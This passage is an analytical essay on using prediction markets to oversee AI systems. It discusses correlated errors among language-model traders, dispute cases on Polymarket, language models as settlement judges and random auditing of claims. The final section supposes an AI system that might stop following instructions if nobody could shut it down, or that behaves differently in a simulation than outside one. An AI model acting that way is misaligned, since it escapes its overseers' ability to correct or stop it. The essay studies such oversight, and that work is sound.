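Language models are likely to break the last condition. If ten copies misread the same function, the later reports confirm the earlier mistake and everyone who made it gets paid. Copies whose errors have a correlation of 0.70 count as at most 1.43 independent traders, while the formula requires six later ones. The proof also assumes that traders get their clues without effort, and Srinivasan and colleagues leave the role of effort and experimental tests of the market to future work.

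Honesty is not the only equilibrium, either. If everyone repeats the opening price, nobody gains by deviating, and everyone earns only the flat fees. If everyone swaps yes and no, traders earn as much as they would by reporting honestly. Srinivasan and colleagues consider these outcomes less plausible, and the first one pays less, but the market has no external check to rule them out. They suggest that an operator with k trusted traders could place them at the end, though the last price would then be only as reliable as those traders.

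### Disputed settlements on Polymarket

In Polymarket's disputes, real money depends on the verdict. To settle a contract, someone proposes an outcome and puts down a deposit. The outcome stands unless someone challenges it in time. After a second challenge, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on the answer, with more votes for those who hold more tokens. Those on the losing side forfeit some of their tokens, so voters too have a reason to guess what the majority will choose.

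Disputes are rare but can involve large sums. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) reports 558 disputed events among 140,582, with a total trading volume of $972 million. In the best-known dispute, traders bet more than $200 million on whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. The token holders ruled that this was not a suit, so a trader who knew exactly what Zelenskyy would wear could still have lost their whole stake.

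Other disputes arose from the wording of the question. The contract on peace between the United States and Iran required a "permanent" end to hostilities, and the two countries announced an interim agreement. Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that the decision fell to token holders, nine of whom controlled half the votes. Saguillo and colleagues mention a contract on the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship, where officials named two winners but the market's rules allowed a payout on only one. In December 2026, users were disputing a contract on the bitcoin wallets of the currency's unidentified creator, Satoshi Nakamoto. According to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review*, the rules count only wallets that the company Arkham attributes to Nakamoto, so even a flawless settlement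 would depend on Arkham's attributions.

Some traders dispute rulings on plainer facts. Two investors sued Polymarket after it settled a contract on the basis that the company Strategy had not sold bitcoin in May 2026. According to Haberler's *Polymarket'in kararı iki yatırımcıyı mahkemeye taşıdı* (2026), they argued that Strategy had disclosed selling 32 bitcoins in an official filing.

The judges may also have bets. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) describes a *Wall Street Journal* analysis that linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome. The Defiant adds that in most disputed markets, the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes. None of this proves that voters decided a case dishonestly, and UMA's co-founder rejected accusations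 of manipulation in the suit case. But a trader with enough votes can buy contracts at a low price and then vote to make them pay out. An oversight market would carry the same risk if a trader could influence the judge, or if the judge were a copy of one of the traders.

### Language models as judges

Wen and colleagues asked five language models to settle 259 of the disputed contracts, using the rules and whatever they could find online from before the vote. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with the token holders in 89.6% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 88.0% and GPT-4o in 78.4%. The researchers counted the vote as the correct answer, so a model that correctly rejected a bad ruling would be scored as wrong. The agreement rates may also be slightly too high, because the researchers relied on a prompt to keep the models from using later information.

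Models were much worse at predicting which contracts would lead to disputes. Given only the rules and dates, the best of four models was right 57% of the time on a set where half the contracts were disputed. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes arise mainly from how events unfold. If so, an overseer can't prevent disputes just by screening the wording of each claim.

In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) gave three models the same search results and 1,189 questions that Kalshi had already settled. The best single model agreed with Kalshi on 82.4% of them. Weighting the three models' independent votes by their confidence raised this to 83.4%, but letting them read each other's reasoning and reconsider lowered it to 76.1%. Kota thinks that confident models talked others out of correct answers. The models' errors were correlated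 (0.53 to 0.69), which helps explain why voting added so little.

The weighted vote's verdicts matched Kalshi on 93% of sports questions but only 58% of questions about companies. Traders would soon learn where the judge was less reliable. If the judge is a language model that anyone can use, they could also run it on the evidence themselves and bet on its answer. The overseer would then learn little more from the price than from asking the judge directly, unless traders also bring evidence that the judge would otherwise have missed.

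Kota suggests letting the models settle a question only when they agree and are confident, and sending the rest to people. The models met this standard on 47% of the questions and matched Kalshi on 97.9% of those. The figures imply that the weighted vote was right on only about 71% of the others. The rule works well on average, but it can't catch errors all the models share. About a dozen of the confident, unanimous answers were wrong, and under this rule nobody would have reviewed them.

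### Auditing a random share

A better protection against shared errors is to check claims at random. Suppose the operator can establish the ground truth for 5% of the claims. After trading closes, it picks that 5% at random, settles those claims according to the truth, and returns all stakes on the rest. No trader's profit then depends on a judge. A trader who believes a claim is 90% likely to be true still does best by moving its price to 0.90, because the random selection reduces the expected profit from every possible trade by the same factor.

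That factor is s, the share of claims audited. Moving the price from 0.50 to 0.90 normally earns 0.368b on average, so when 5% of claims are audited it earns 0.018b, or 1.8 if b is 100. A search that costs 25 is then no longer worthwhile. The operator can restore the incentive by multiplying b by 1/s.

| Share audited | Expected profit, b = 100 | b that restores 36.8 | Stake needed at that b | Operator's largest loss on an audited claim |
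|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36.8 | 100 | 161 | 69 |
| 20% | 7.4 | 500 | 805 | 347 |
| 5% | 1.8 | 2,000 | 3,219 | 1,386 |
| 1% | 0.4 | 10,000 | 16,094 | 6,931 |

The larger b doesn't raise the operator's average loss per claim, because an operator that audits 5% of claims pays out only on those. But the operator needs larger reserves and the traders need larger stakes. In a market that uses points, the operator can multiply everyone's allowance by the same factor as b. It must not increase only the winnings, because traders could then profit from bets they believed to be unfavourable.

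Larger payments don't make up for having fewer results to learn from. If 5% of claims are audited, it takes about 1,120 claims to produce the 56 settlements that the informed trader needed to reach half the wealth. Traders must also be unable to predict which claims the lottery will pick, or they will research only those.

Returning the stakes on unaudited claims is essential. If the judge settled those claims instead, the profitable price in the flawed-program example, where the judge says yes with probability 0.8, would fall only from 0.80 to 0.76. The operator would have to audit more than 37.5% of such claims to bring the price below 0.50.

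The audit must also establish the truth. If a panel of experts conducts it, traders will try to predict the panel's verdict, and the price will move toward the verdict they expect. This is still an improvement if the panel makes fewer mistakes than the ordinary judge, and auditing only a few claims lets the operator spend far more on each one.

### Questions nobody can check

No subsidy works when s is zero. Suppose traders are betting on whether an AI system would keep following instructions even if nobody could shut it down. Testing this directly would mean giving up the ability to shut it down. If traders know that the operator will always return their stakes, they have nothing to gain from examining the evidence, and the price stays at its opening value whatever b is.

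Audits can give traders a reason to price some uncheckable claims accurately, if traders can't distinguish them from checkable ones. If 5% of a mixed group will be audited and every claim in it looks equally likely to be chosen, traders have the same incentive on each claim. But capable traders will often recognize a claim that nobody could check, and will put their effort into the others.

The operator could instead audit a related claim, such as whether the system follows instructions in a simulation where nobody seems able to shut it down. Traders would then have a reason to predict how the system behaves in the simulation, but somebody else would have to decide how much that reveals about how it behaves outside the simulation. Models that have learned to trade honestly on audited claims might also report honestly on unaudited ones, but that depends on how their training generalizes, since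 they can't profit by correcting errors in claims that won't be audited.
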